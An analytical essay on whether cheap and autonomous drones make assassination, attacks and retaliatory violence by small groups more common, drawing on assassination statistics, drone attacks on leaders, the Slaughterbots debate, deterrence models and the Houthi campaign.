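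The record should also include which weapons each group used before it had drones. A group that already fired mortars from several kilometers away was fairly safe, so drones mainly give it better accuracy or lower costs. A group that relied on gunmen also gains safety. If total attacks rose mainly among groups that had relied on gunmen, greater safety for the attackers would be a likely cause. If they rose just as much among groups with mortars, cost or accuracy would be a better explanation.

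## Do drones make assassination more common?

An assassin has to kill one particular person, whereas a militia that misses one truck can attack another. The assassin must know where the victim will be, get a weapon there, and escape afterwards or accept the consequences. In most known assassination attempts with drones, people steered the drone or sent it to a fixed location. These cases are therefore evidence about the effects of attacking from a distance, and sometimes about the effects of cheap weapons, but not about weapons that choose their own targets.

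### Killing a bully by ambush

People in small societies without police sometimes kill members of their own group who bully or threaten the rest. According to Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, hunter-gatherers most often choose an executioner in advance, typically a relative of the victim, who ambushes and kills him. Sometimes several people attack together, or one man kills on his own and the community approves.

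A weapon and surprise protect the killer during the attack, but he also needs protection afterwards. Wrangham points out that someone who kills without the community's agreement looks like a danger to everyone else, who may then kill him. Choosing one of the victim's relatives as the killer probably helps too, because a family that wanted revenge would have to take it on one of its own. In the decision rule, the ambush lowers r, the chance of losing the attacker, and the community's agreement brings the expected punishment (qR) close to zero even if everyone knows who did it.

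Chimpanzees have no language, so they can't agree on a victim beforehand, and a bully is more likely to lead a gang attack than to be the target of one. Wrangham reviewed 13 severe gang attacks by chimpanzees on adult males of their own group, seven of which killed the victim. The dominant male was more often an attacker than a victim, and attackers were hurt in three cases.

Wrangham doubts that better weapons gave humans the ability to kill bullies. Fossils suggest that people began to grow less aggressive about 300,000 years ago, which he attributes to such killings. Good spears existed long before that, by 400,000 years ago, and the earliest known arrows came long after, 60,000 to 70,000 years ago. His argument is indirect, because nobody knows how often people killed bullies at the time. Spears may also have been necessary, even if they weren't enough.

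When other people support a killing, the killer gets both helpers and protection from revenge. A drone can replace some of the helpers, so fewer people have to join the plot, but it can't make the victim's followers or the police accept the death. Drones are therefore most useful to someone whose community will shelter him and who lacks only a way to reach the victim.

### How often assassins try and succeed

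In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken counted 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders from 1875 to 2004, about 2.3 a year worldwide. In 251 of these, the attacker used the weapon, for example by firing a shot or setting off a bomb. Fifty-nine of those 251 attempts killed the leader, just under one in four.

Attackers used guns in more than half of the attempts and explosives in just under a third. Guns killed the leader in roughly 30 percent of the attacks in which someone fired, and bombs in about 7 percent of the attacks in which they exploded. Bombs also killed and injured far more bystanders. Most small armed drones carry explosives, so judging by these figures, drones would be worse than guns for killing one person. But a drone pilot with a camera can follow a moving target, which a hidden bomb can't do, so drones may succeed more often than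 bombs have.

Attempts on national leaders are so rare that researchers would struggle to detect any effect of drones on their frequency. At the historical rate, about 23 attempts would occur in ten years, but chance alone would often move that total by five in either direction. If drones made attempts a fifth more common, the expected total would be about 28, an increase that chance could also explain.

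Attackers target local officials far more often than national leaders. The political scientists Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley documented attacks by Mexican drug cartels on hundreds of local officials and candidates between 2007 and 2012. Attacks on national leaders worldwide took decades to reach that number. Trejo and Ley found that cartels attacked more around local elections and in places where conflict between parties left mayors without federal protection. The cartels wanted to control local government, and a gunman could usually reach a mayor.

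Assassins still commonly use guns even where drones are available. In November 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan in western Mexico, at a crowded festival, even though Manzo had bodyguards. Cartels in the surrounding state had been dropping explosives from drones for years.

### Drone attacks by armed groups and plotters

The table lists prominent cases in which someone other than a government used drones to attack a leader or official, or allegedly planned to. It isn't complete.

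| Target | Probable attacker | Evidence of responsibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security chief of Baja California, at home in Tecate, Mexico, July 2018 | A cartel | Weak; mostly the setting and method | Explosives failed to go off |
| President Nicolás Maduro, at a parade in Caracas, August 2018 | Venezuelan opponents, including former soldiers | Fairly strong; a self-described organizer explained the plot to CNN | Maduro unhurt, seven soldiers injured |
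| Commanders at al-Anad air base, Yemen, January 2019 | The Houthis | Strong; they claimed it | A senior intelligence commander and several others died |
| Prime Minister Mustafa al-Kadhimi, at home in Baghdad, November 2021 | A militia with ties to Iran | Moderate; unnamed officials blamed militias, which denied it | House hit, guards injured, al-Kadhimi survived |
| General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, at a ceremony in Gebeit, Sudan, July 2024 | The Rapid Support Forces | Moderate; the army blamed them, they denied it | Burhan unhurt, five people died |
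| Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's house in Caesarea, Israel, October 2024 | Hezbollah | Strong; it claimed the attack | House hit, Netanyahu away |
| Prime Minister Bart De Wever and other Belgian politicians, October 2025 | Young suspects whom prosecutors called jihadist-inspired | Prosecutors' allegation | Police made arrests before any attack |

The Houthis, who govern territory and have Iran's help, carried out the only attack here that killed its apparent target. Hezbollah and the Rapid Support Forces are also much stronger than a typical small group. Tecate, Caracas and the Belgian plot are better evidence of what a few people can do by themselves, and none of them harmed the intended victim.

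In Caracas, the attackers used two commercial drones. One exploded in the air near the parade and the other crashed into an apartment building. Maduro blamed Colombia's president and other foreigners, but his government never proved they were involved. The alleged Belgian plotters had made much less progress. Police found a homemade device that wouldn't have worked, and prosecutors said there were signs that the suspects meant to build a drone that could carry a load.

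Four of these attacks targeted national leaders or their homes, and all four leaders survived. Four attacks are too few to show much about how deadly drones are. All four would fail about 75 percent of the time if drones had the 7 percent success rate of bombs (0.93^4), and about 24 percent of the time even if they had the 30 percent success rate of guns (0.7^4).

It is also unclear how many of the attacks would have happened without drones. Hezbollah could hardly have sent a gunman to Netanyahu's home during a war, so that attack probably would not have. Militias in Baghdad had already fired many rockets into the district where al-Kadhimi lived, and drones may mainly have let them aim at his house. Maduro's opponents had used other violence before 2018, including an attack from a stolen police helicopter in 2017. Some of them might have tried to kill him without drones, though a gunman would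 have had trouble getting past the soldiers around him.

### Targeted killing by states

Governments have used drones to kill far more people they specifically targeted than small groups have. The United States carried out more than 100 drone strikes in Pakistan in 2010, compared with about ten from 2004 through 2007. It very rarely sent commandos there, so most of these strikes probably did not replace raids. This is good evidence that distance can make attackers more willing to use violence, at least when they are states at war. But the drones were expensive, and American intelligence agencies could spend weeks finding and following one person, which few small groups can do.

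States also accuse each other of plots that outsiders can't check. Yeshiva World News' *IRAN THREAT*, from November 2026, relays a report in the newspaper *Israel Hayom* of intelligence that Iran was planning to assassinate President Trump and senior officials, possibly with explosive drones. The report cites Israeli and American officials, whose governments are hostile to Iran. Even if the intelligence is accurate, it concerns a state's plans and is little evidence of whether drones encourage small groups to kill.

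Russia said in December 2025 that Ukraine had sent 91 drones toward one of President Putin's residences. Ukraine denied it, and American news organizations reported that US intelligence had found no attempt on Putin. A count of drone assassination attempts that relied on official accusations would include this disputed case.

### The *Slaughterbots* scenario

Many people first heard of autonomous assassination through *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released in November 2017. In the film, palm-sized drones recognize people's faces and kill them with small explosive charges, and unknown attackers use them against members of Congress and student activists. The film combines assassination with mass killing, but the two need separate assessment.

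Russell was mainly worried about mass killing. In an interview with Crowder (2017), he said the film was meant to show that autonomous weapons can become weapons of mass destruction because an attacker can launch as many as it wants. Launching a million piloted drones would take a great many pilots, whom autonomy makes unnecessary. With only a few dozen drones, he said, "you may as well pilot them yourself." An assassin usually needs far fewer than that, so by Russell's reasoning autonomy adds little to traditional assassination.

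The best-known critic was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) carries the opening of his article, in which he calls the film effective propaganda but "very much science fiction." He objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
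- No effective defense against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Events since then have supported some of these objections more than others. Ukraine has shown that defenders can stop most large drones with interceptors, at least with a national effort, but not that they could stop a palm-sized drone in a city street. Scharre's confidence in governments' control of weapons looks less justified, since armed groups in Africa and the Middle East have captured military drones or received them from sponsors. These groups have also coordinated larger attacks. *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) cited one in Syria with 13 drones, and the attack at Gao involved about 25. Both were far smaller than the attacks in the film, which shows thousands of drones.

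Scharre expected armed groups to attack with more drones and greater autonomy, and doubted only that the attacks would reach the scale of mass destruction. Armed groups have since attacked with more drones, but evidence of greater autonomy is much harder to find. Much of Scharre's dispute with Russell was about how institutions would respond. In an excerpt published by CNAS (2018), he wrote that people can disagree about this even when they agree about what is technically possible.

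A lone assassin doesn't need mass production or a coordinated swarm, so most of Scharre's objections don't apply to him. They apply better to the film's attack on the students. War on the Rocks quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's warning that a million small drones could single out and kill "a prescribed category of people." To do that, an attacker would need to know who belongs to the category, what they look like and roughly where they are. A government with identity records and cameras could gather this information about its dissidents much more easily than a small group could.

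Choussat (2026) revived the argument in *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*. He argues that most of the technology needed is already on the battlefield, and that autonomous drones could let terrorists assassinate political targets or kill large numbers of civilians. He notes that killing indiscriminately takes less capable software than picking out a protected target, which makes mass killing technically easier than assassination, even though it needs many more drones.

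Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised practical objections to the article. One pointed out that terrorists who want to kill a crowd already have rifles and trucks, and thought drones were more likely to be used by disillusioned, technically skilled individuals for assassination. Others argued that intelligence services are good at catching groups that have to coordinate, and that a complicated weapon needs testing, which is hard to do in secret. In reply, a commenter argued that once armies mass-produce autonomous drones, armed groups will get them through smugglers and sponsors, as the Houthis got long-range drones.

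The point about coordination is convincing for a swarm but weaker for an individual, who has no accomplices to inform on him. The most plausible version of the scenario is therefore one skilled person using one drone to attack one victim. That person would not need an autonomous drone, and the attackers in Caracas did not use one.

### What stops most would-be assassins?

Most people never consider killing a politician, whatever weapons are available. Among those who do, the obstacles vary. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people for the US Secret Service who had attacked or nearly attacked prominent Americans between 1949 and 1996. Some wanted fame, and some hoped that the police would kill them. Fear of capture evidently does little to restrain such people, and using a drone might even deprive those who want fame of attention.

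Fear of capture matters more to people who want to stay free, but they can often pay someone else to take the risk. In June 2025, a 15-year-old with a pistol shot the Colombian senator and presidential hopeful Miguel Uribe Turbay at a rally in Bogotá. Guards caught the boy within minutes, and Uribe died two months later. Armed groups in Colombia carried out well over a hundred drone attacks that year, yet whoever ordered this killing used a teenager. Whether a drone would have better hidden who ordered it is a separate question.

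Drones most clearly help an attacker reach a protected target, because they can cross a fence or a line of guards that would stop a gunman. This matters most for presidents, prime ministers and generals, and much less for a mayor who walks to work. A rifle also lets an attacker strike from some distance. The man who shot at Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024 flew his drone near the site about two hours earlier to look around, then fired from a rooftop, wounding Trump in the ear and killing a spectator. He may have chosen a gun for the attack because he already knew how to shoot and would have had to learn how to arm a drone.

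An attacker also needs to know where the target is. Officials announce public events in advance, and many people know where officials live. But Netanyahu wasn't home when Hezbollah hit his house. Drones that follow preset coordinates, like some of those War on the Rocks describes in the 2018 attack in Syria, can also strike a place when the target isn't there. A pilot with a camera can check whether the target has arrived, if the drone gets close enough and stays in the air long enough.

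Autonomy would make some parts of a drone assassination easier. Jamming is most likely around well-protected leaders, and a drone that needs no radio link could keep flying through it. Facial recognition software could also search a small area when the attacker knows roughly where the target is. But the group would still have to find out if a minister had changed her plans that morning, and the drone might kill the wrong person. Crowder quotes Russell as saying that a weapon in a swarm could be only 50 percent reliable and still be good enough, but an assassin with one drone and one chance would want a much more reliable weapon.

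Autonomy would therefore make the most difference to an actor that already wants to kill a heavily guarded person, knows roughly where that person will be, and can't get a pilot's signal through to the drone. There are probably few such actors, but a single assassination can have large political effects, though not always the ones the assassin wanted. Jones and Olken found that countries were more likely to move toward democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after one survived an attempt.

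### How protection has changed

Bodyguards have long planned mainly for people with guns, knives and bombs, and now they also have to plan for drones. An early warning came in 2013, when a protester landed a small, harmless drone a few steps from Chancellor Angela Merkel at a campaign event in Dresden. Governments now commonly ban flights around major political events and use equipment that detects or disables drones. Organizers can also move a speech indoors or avoid publishing a leader's exact schedule.

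After the Butler shooting, the US Secret Service began using bulletproof glass at Trump's outdoor rallies and expanded its own use of drones for surveillance. The power to stop dangerous drones had belonged to a few federal agencies, but Congress later gave state and local police more of that power and provided $500 million for equipment and related costs. Scharre's claim that defenders would adapt seems right for the protection of top government officials.

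Few mayors, judges or candidates can get the same protection. Jamming can also disrupt other people's communications in a busy town, and a drone that guards bring down may fall on a crowd. Candidates who protect themselves by appearing only indoors and announcing events at the last minute will meet fewer voters.

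## Does deterrence hold when the attacker risks none of its own people?

Deterrence works when an actor decides against an attack because it expects to suffer for it. Guards may kill its people during the attack, or the victim's side may find and punish it later. These two kinds of reciprocal risk are separate terms in the decision rule, rL and qR respectively. A drone removes most of the danger during the attack, but the danger of later punishment falls only if nobody can identify the sender or the sender has little that anyone can strike.

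### A worked example

Suppose a faction is considering an attack on a police post. The numbers below are invented.

| | Gunmen | Drone | Drone, with punishment less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (pB) | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Material cost (c) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Danger during the attack (rL) | 0.3 × 150 = 45 | 0.02 × 150 = 3 | 0.02 × 150 = 3 |
| Later punishment (qR) | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
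| Net value | −40 | −14 | +6 |

Using a drone lowers the expected gain by 20 units but saves 42 units of danger and 4 of material. The attack still isn't worthwhile, because the faction expects punishment worth 40 units. It becomes worthwhile only if the chance of punishment falls below 52 percent.

Even without punishment, the attack by gunmen would be worth zero (50 − 5 − 45), because the danger from the guards cancels out the gain. With the drone, fear of punishment is almost all that restrains the faction. A town with good guards and bad detectives might be fairly safe from gunmen but not from drones.

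The chance of punishment depends on more than detective work:

q = a × e

Here a is the chance that the victim's side identifies the attacker, and e is the chance that it then punishes the attacker. If a government identifies 90 percent of attackers but can punish only 45 percent of those it identifies, q is about 0.4 and the faction attacks.

Punishment also deters only if the faction can avoid it by holding back. Suppose the government will do the faction 30 units of harm if it holds back and 40 if it attacks. The attack then adds only 10 units of punishment and is worth 30 − 1 − 3 − 10 = +16. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued similarly in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot someone who moves works only if that person believes standing still will save him. Groups already at war often have no such assurance.

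### Who sent the drone?

Wreckage can show who built a drone, but it is weaker evidence of who launched it or gave the order. In the cases below, people steered the drones or sent them to chosen targets, so the cases are evidence about attacks from a distance. They are also prominent cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how often attackers are identified.

On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The Islamic Resistance in Iraq, a name several Iran-backed militias used, claimed attacks on American bases that day. The shared name did not protect them for long. The United States singled out Kataib Hezbollah, one of the strongest of the militias. American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on 2 February and killed one of the group's commanders in Baghdad five days later. In December 2024, American prosecutors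 charged an Iranian businessman, alleging that his company had made the drone's navigation system. Italy arrested him but released him within a month, so identifying him did not lead to punishment.

The threat of punishment seems to have restrained the militias. They had attacked American troops in Iraq and Syria more than 160 times since October 2023, but after the attack on Tower 22 the attacks there nearly stopped for several months. Kataib Hezbollah announced that it was suspending attacks on 30 January, before the main American strikes. Iran and Iraq's government had also pressed the militias to stop, so fear of American retaliation was probably only part of the reason.

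Attribution was harder after drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant in September 2019. The Houthis of Yemen claimed the attack, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. UN experts later concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack, partly because the weapons lacked the range to reach the plant from Houthi territory. No country bombed Iran in response. A false claim of responsibility can evidently help protect the real attacker, and a government may want more than strong suspicion before it risks war.

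Similar doubts arose in the war around Yemen in 2026. *The Battle for Bab Al-Mandeb is Becoming a Contest for Regional Power*, from the London defense institute RUSI, describes several attacks on Saudi Arabia that September. The Houthis claimed strikes on Riyadh and on an oil facility at Yanbu, but denied sending a drone toward Mecca. An Iran-aligned group in southern Iraq reportedly carried out another drone attack, on a major Saudi pipeline. The Houthis had reason to deny the Mecca attack whether or not they were responsible, because attacking Islam's holiest city could lose them support among Muslims. That loss would punish them even if no army retaliated.

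Victims can also have reasons to name a culprit too quickly. On 11 August 2026, something hit the *Tihamah*, an Egyptian-owned cargo ship anchored near the entrance to the Red Sea. MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026) reports that Yemen's government, which is at war with the Houthis, blamed them for four deaths. The Houthis had not claimed the attack, and a British maritime agency had received a report only of an "unknown projectile." Gulf News' *Yemen coastguard says six killed in Houthi strike on ship* (2026) gives a higher toll. An alternative headline on the same page says the Houthis claimed an attack on a Saudi ship carrying military equipment, but it is unclear whether they meant the *Tihamah*.

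Most armed groups at war make attribution easy because they want credit for their attacks. For them, q depends mainly on whether the enemy can reach them. For a person or small cell that wants to stay anonymous, q also depends on whether the enemy can identify them. In September 2025, reported drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for several hours, and in the following weeks the Danish police did not publicly identify anyone responsible. There was no wreckage to examine, but a drone that explodes usually leaves some.

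Autonomy could make attackers somewhat harder to identify. Police can sometimes find a pilot by tracing the radio signal, but an autonomous weapon doesn't need that signal. Investigators may still be able to trace its parts or software to a buyer. There are no documented attacks by armed groups using autonomous weapons, so the size of this effect is untested.

### Can a cheap threat deter?

In *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2014) argues that weapons that put none of their users at risk can strengthen deterrence. Strategists have long held that a threat is most believable when the side making it gives up or risks something. During the Cold War, the United States stationed troops in Germany whose deaths in a Soviet invasion would have drawn it into the war. Zegart objects that such a commitment shows a willingness to start fighting but not to continue. A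 government can continue a drone campaign much longer because it loses no pilots and spends less money. She put the price of a Reaper drone at about $12 million, a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, and the cost of keeping one American service member in Afghanistan at $2.1 million a year.

Zegart later surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers attending two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. Their answers suggested that costly threats are less credible than theorists had assumed. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she concludes that drones help a state sustain a long campaign, make precise punishment more certain, and shift the relative costs of war in its favor.

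In the decision rule, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. But criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. If armed groups respond the same way, a government that can watch their commanders for weeks and strike whenever one appears may deter them better than one that threatens an unlikely invasion.

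But a survey measures what officers think, which may differ from what leaders do in a crisis. These officers' governments had sent them to study in the United States, so their views may not represent those of its adversaries. Zegart was also on the board of Kratos, which makes the Valkyrie combat drone, when she published the research. Her claim is narrower than the Stanford headline, covering only future drones that resemble fighter jets and are used by states whose opponents have no armed drones. She also acknowledges in her 2014 essay that some adversaries have no "return addresses," which is the difficulty with deterring small actors.

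Her reasoning assumes that the public will support a war for longer if it puts no soldiers at risk. Alparone and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, tested part of this in Italy, Poland and Germany. Telling people that drones reduce the danger to soldiers did not significantly change support for drone strikes relative to traditional operations. Presenting the strikes in ethical and moral terms reduced support for drones. Walsh, in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, reports "important but nuanced" effects in experiments with Americans. How long a country can sustain a drone campaign may therefore depend on more than avoiding casualties among its own soldiers.

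Small groups can also make threats without risking their own people. A gang that demands money from a bus company could threaten to burn one bus a week until the company pays. If the gang had to send gunmen past guards, the owner might expect it to give up after losing a few of them. He has less reason to expect that if it sends drones. The ability to keep attacking can therefore help a gang extort money, just as it helps a government deter attacks.

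Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, consider six uses of drones and find that their effects depend on who uses them and against whom. They expect drones to be poor tools for coercing a state with good air defenses, because a threat doesn't work if the attacker can't carry it out. Drones work better against militants without such defenses. Surveillance drones might prevent a war between two states, since an army that relies on surprise may not attack if it expects the other side to see it coming.

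Horowitz and colleagues also expected drones to be useful to armed groups, especially those short of people, which could send drones in place of suicide bombers. A suicide bombing always kills a member of the group (r = 1), so using a drone instead helps the group a lot if that person is hard to replace. In such a group, drones partly replace suicide bombings, but they also let the group keep attacking after it runs out of volunteers.

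Horowitz and colleagues judged that the drones of 2016 would do poorly against strong air defenses. Long-range drones have since reached targets in countries with such defenses, at least partly because the attackers sent so many. Their broader conclusion still seems right. Drones can make a government more likely to punish a militia with known bases, but they can also make attacks safer for the militia without giving its enemy anything new to retaliate against.

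### Weapons that everyone has

Anthropologists have studied communities in which nearly every man could kill any other. James Woodburn, who worked with the Hadza of Tanzania, argued in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982) that their hunting weapons helped keep them equal. If a man tried to dominate the others, any of them could shoot him in his sleep or ambush him in the bush, however strong he was. *Egalitarianism and democratized access to lethal weaponry: a neglected approach* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2020) takes up this kind of explanation.

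In *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics*, Harvey (2014) proposes that clubs, sticks and stones created a balance of deterrence within early human groups. Since nobody could safely impose his will by force, he argues, people had to persuade enough of the others to join them, and being useful to the group became the best way to gain influence. Harvey cites a saying that the anthropologist Richard Lee recorded among the Bushmen of southern Africa, in which the speaker declares, "We are none of us big, and others small," and then says he is going to get his arrows. The saying fits the theory well, but it comes from recent foragers and can't show what happened when people first used weapons.

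*The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Phillips, Li and Kendall, 2014) uses a computer model to show how shared weapons could favor cooperation. The model simulated populations of 40 players who repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both players cooperated, each earned three points, and if both cheated, each earned one. A player who cheated a cooperator earned five points and left the other with none. Players with more points had more offspring, who used the same strategy. The study compared 25 strategies over 100 generations.

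In the version with weapons, a dispute broke out whenever a player had cheated or been cheated a total of 200 times. Each dispute carried a 5 percent chance of death, the same for everyone. Cheats got into disputes more often, so more of them died.

| Strategies | Average generations survived without weapons | With weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cooperative strategies | 38.1 | 43.7 |
| 11 uncooperative strategies | 14.8 | 6.0 |
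| "Always cooperate" alone | 24.3 | 47.7 |

The players who always cooperated gained most, although cheats could exploit them. But this result assumes that both sides of a dispute face the same danger. Suppose a cheat gets into ten disputes in a lifetime and a cooperator gets into four. If each dispute carries a 5 percent risk of death, the cheat has about a 60 percent chance of surviving them all and the cooperator about 81 percent. If the cheat attacks from a distance and faces a risk of only 0.5 percent each time, his chance rises to 95 percent. He is then more likely to survive than the cooperator, even though he gets into more than twice as many disputes.

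Phillips and colleagues also don't let the players in their model avoid disputes or choose when to attack, and they assume that cheating causes violence. But they cite 22 killings among the !Kung of southern Africa, many of which seemed to have random causes. Only four looked like the community's punishment of violent or disruptive people. Shared weapons may stop a bully from ruling a camp but still leave people in it at risk of being killed.

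Cheap drones could restrain a local strongman in the same way if people he had wronged could use them to get past his bodyguards. But drones could also help him repress people. Horowitz and colleagues note that autocrats have historically struggled to do this when large numbers of soldiers were unwilling to fire on fellow citizens. A ruler with armed drones needs fewer people who are willing to fire, and autonomy could reduce the number further. Whether drones restrain powerful people therefore depends on whether those people can keep everyone else from getting them.

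### When does it pay to strike first?

Rivals who can kill each other may both hold back, or one may attack before the other does. Which happens depends largely on whether the victim's side could still retaliate. Suppose a gang leader values the death of a rival at 60 units, and revenge by the rival's followers would do him 100 units of harm. If they have an 80 percent chance of taking revenge, the killing is worth 60 − 80 = −20, and he leaves the rival alone. If killing the rival would scatter the followers and leave them only a 30 percent chance, the killing is worth 60 − 30 = +30.

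Fear that a rival will attack first can make a potential attacker strike even when retaliation is likely. If he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the rival will attack first and do him 100 units of harm, waiting is worth −40 to him. Attacking is worth −20, so if it would remove the danger of the rival's attack, it seems the better choice.

Small drones are easy to hide, so a surprise attack is unlikely to destroy all of a group's weapons. The group is therefore more likely to be able to retaliate, which gives its rivals a reason not to attack. But a group's leader is often easier to find than its drones. If nobody else can pay the fighters and choose targets, killing the leader may prevent retaliation. Mutual restraint should therefore be more stable between groups with several capable commanders than between groups that each depend on one person.

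The survivors also have to know whom to blame. People in a small camp can often work out who fired an arrow, but in a city with five gangs, one gang could send an unmarked drone at another and let a third take the blame. Autonomous weapons might also make rivals more fearful. The number of trained pilots a group has roughly indicates how many piloted drones it can launch at once, but is little help in predicting the size of an autonomous attack.

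### The Houthis since 2023

The Houthis should be easier to deter with the threat of punishment than most small actors, because they claim most of their attacks and their ports, airports and power stations are easy to find. They are also unusually strong, with a large army, missiles and Iranian help, so they barely count as a small actor. Their campaign is evidence about the effects of distance and, to some extent, low cost, but not autonomy, because people choose the targets of their long-range drones.

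In November 2023, the Houthis began attacking ships in and near the Red Sea, saying they did so to support the Palestinians in Gaza. By January 2025, they had attacked more than 100 merchant ships, sunk two and killed four sailors.

| Period | Pressure or agreement | What the Houthis did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 – January 2025 | American and British airstrikes; Israeli strikes from July 2024 | Kept attacking ships and Israel |
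| January 2025 | Ceasefire in Gaza | Paused most attacks |
| March – May 2025 | Much heavier American bombing, then a deal through Oman | Stopped attacking American ships, but not Israel |
| July 2025 | No comparable campaign to protect merchant ships | Sank two more merchant ships |
| October 2025 | New ceasefire in Gaza | Paused attacks on ships and Israel |
| July – December 2026 | Airstrikes by a Saudi-led coalition | Attacked Saudi ships, cities and energy facilities |

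A year of moderate bombing did not stop the Houthis' attacks on shipping. The heavier American campaign of 2025 produced a deal, but it protected only American ships. The Houthis seem to have responded to punishment by no longer attacking the ships of the country that imposed it. The two ceasefires in Gaza brought wider pauses in the attacks, which suggests that the Houthis also had political motives that bombing did not remove.

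Somali pirates, who operated in nearby waters, are a useful comparison because they had to board ships themselves. Attacks attributed to them fell from 237 in 2011 to 15 in 2013, after shipping companies put armed guards on board and navies patrolled the area. Armed guards can endanger pirates who try to board, but not a crew launching weapons from land. The comparison is limited because the pirates wanted ransoms and had no government or army to protect them. Still, it supports the view that attackers who strike from a distance avoid an effective kind of deterrence.

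A ceasefire between the Houthis and Saudi Arabia largely held from 2022 until July 2026. The Houthis could hit Saudi oil plants and Saudi Arabia could bomb Yemen, which may have helped keep the peace. The two sides dispute how the ceasefire ended. Xinhua's *Yemen's Houthis claim downed Saudi drone; Red Sea tanker reports close splash* (2026) reports that the Houthis banned Saudi-linked shipping and claimed attacks on commercial vessels, and that the Saudi-led coalition then launched airstrikes. DeCamp, writing for an antiwar site, says in *Yemen's Ansar Allah Offers Saudi Arabia Ceasefire Proposal Through Oman* (2026) that Saudi Arabia restarted the war by bombing Sanaa's airport. If he is right, the Houthis may have expected punishment even if they held back, and the threat of Saudi strikes would have deterred them much less.

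The Houthis got results with a threat. The day after they declared the shipping ban on 20 July 2026, four Saudi oil tankers turned back, according to Arab News' *Why are the Houthis miscalculating this time around?* (2026). Attacks soon followed. *Houthis Escalate Red Sea Campaign, Claim Eighth Saudi Tanker Attack* (Schuler, 2026) reports that by 5 August the group had openly claimed its eighth attack on a Saudi tanker.

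By September, Houthi fighters had seized the port of Mocha and islands near the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, and RUSI saw little incentive for the group to de-escalate. RUSI says other countries hesitated to join the war because the Houthis said they were banning only Saudi-linked ships, which gave those countries less reason to intervene, and because potential allies of Saudi Arabia feared strikes on their own territory. In the equation for q, a was high because everyone could identify the attackers, but e was lower because their long-range weapons made punishing them more dangerous. Drones can therefore protect their owners from retaliation as well as from the risks of the attack itself.

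Saudi Arabia responded with force. Xinhua's *Houthis report 15 killed in Saudi strikes as coalition says drone intercepted* (2026) reports the Houthis' claim that Saudi forces carried out 128 air and missile strikes in 24 hours in early December. The coalition said it had shot down another Houthi drone heading toward the Riyadh region. Drones are only part of the Houthi arsenal. CNA's *Saudi, Houthis trade strikes targeting capitals* (2026) describes a cruise missile that Saudi Arabia shot down on 28 November. Cheriyan's *Saudi-led coalition launches response as Houthis threaten strikes targeting Riyadh* (2026) reports that a ballistic missile hit a pier on Farasan Island a week later. The Houthis might well have fought this war without drones, but they probably could not have launched as many attacks.

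On 30 November, the Houthis announced that they had sent Saudi Arabia a ceasefire proposal through Oman. Hürriyet Daily News' *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia* lists terms including open ports and airports in both countries, unrestricted oil exports, and the use of oil revenue for public salaries. The airstrikes may have made the group more willing to negotiate, but these terms would also give it much of what it wanted from the fighting. Saudi Arabia had not replied when the Houthis announced the offer, and both sides were still attacking each other a week later.

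## Do cheap strikes set off cycles of retaliation?

Retaliation can deter the next attack or provoke it. A gang that strikes back hopes its rival will stop, but the rival may now have a death to avenge. Cheap drones make it easier both to strike first and to strike back, so a small increase in first attacks could lead to a much larger increase in violence. Most research on retaliation concerns feuds, rockets and airstrikes. It is relevant to weapons that kill from a distance, and sometimes to cheap weapons, but hardly any of it concerns autonomous ones.

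### How a feud works

In a feud, two groups take turns killing each other's members in revenge for earlier killings. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described the feuds of Montenegro in *Blood Revenge* (1984), using older records and his fieldwork from the 1960s. Montenegrins belonged to households, clans and tribes. When a man killed someone from another clan, the victim's clan could kill him or another man of his clan, and avengers sometimes chose someone more important than the killer. Women were not legitimate targets, so they could work outdoors while the men stayed inside. Otterbein, in *Feuding*, notes that in the feuding societies he knew, local groups of relatives with a common ancestor usually mattered more than households or clans.

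A clan that left a killing unavenged lost honor, and its neighbors might conclude that they could safely take its pastures. Revenge therefore protected the clan against people who had nothing to do with the killing, but only if those people knew who had taken revenge. An avenger wants credit, so the anonymity a drone may offer is of little use to him.

Montenegrin feuds often ended with a truce and a court of respected men, who counted the dead and wounded on both sides and set a payment for the difference. The Enga also settle wars with compensation. The Montenegrin killer might also have to humble himself before the victim's family, with the murder weapon hanging from his neck. *Blood Feud as Gift Exchange* (Darovec, 2017) treats ritual humiliation as part of a customary system for resolving conflict. Boehm thought such rules kept killings from growing into open war between clans that needed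 each other against the Ottomans.

Drones could make these rules harder to follow, because a drone that hits a house may kill women and children the rules protect.

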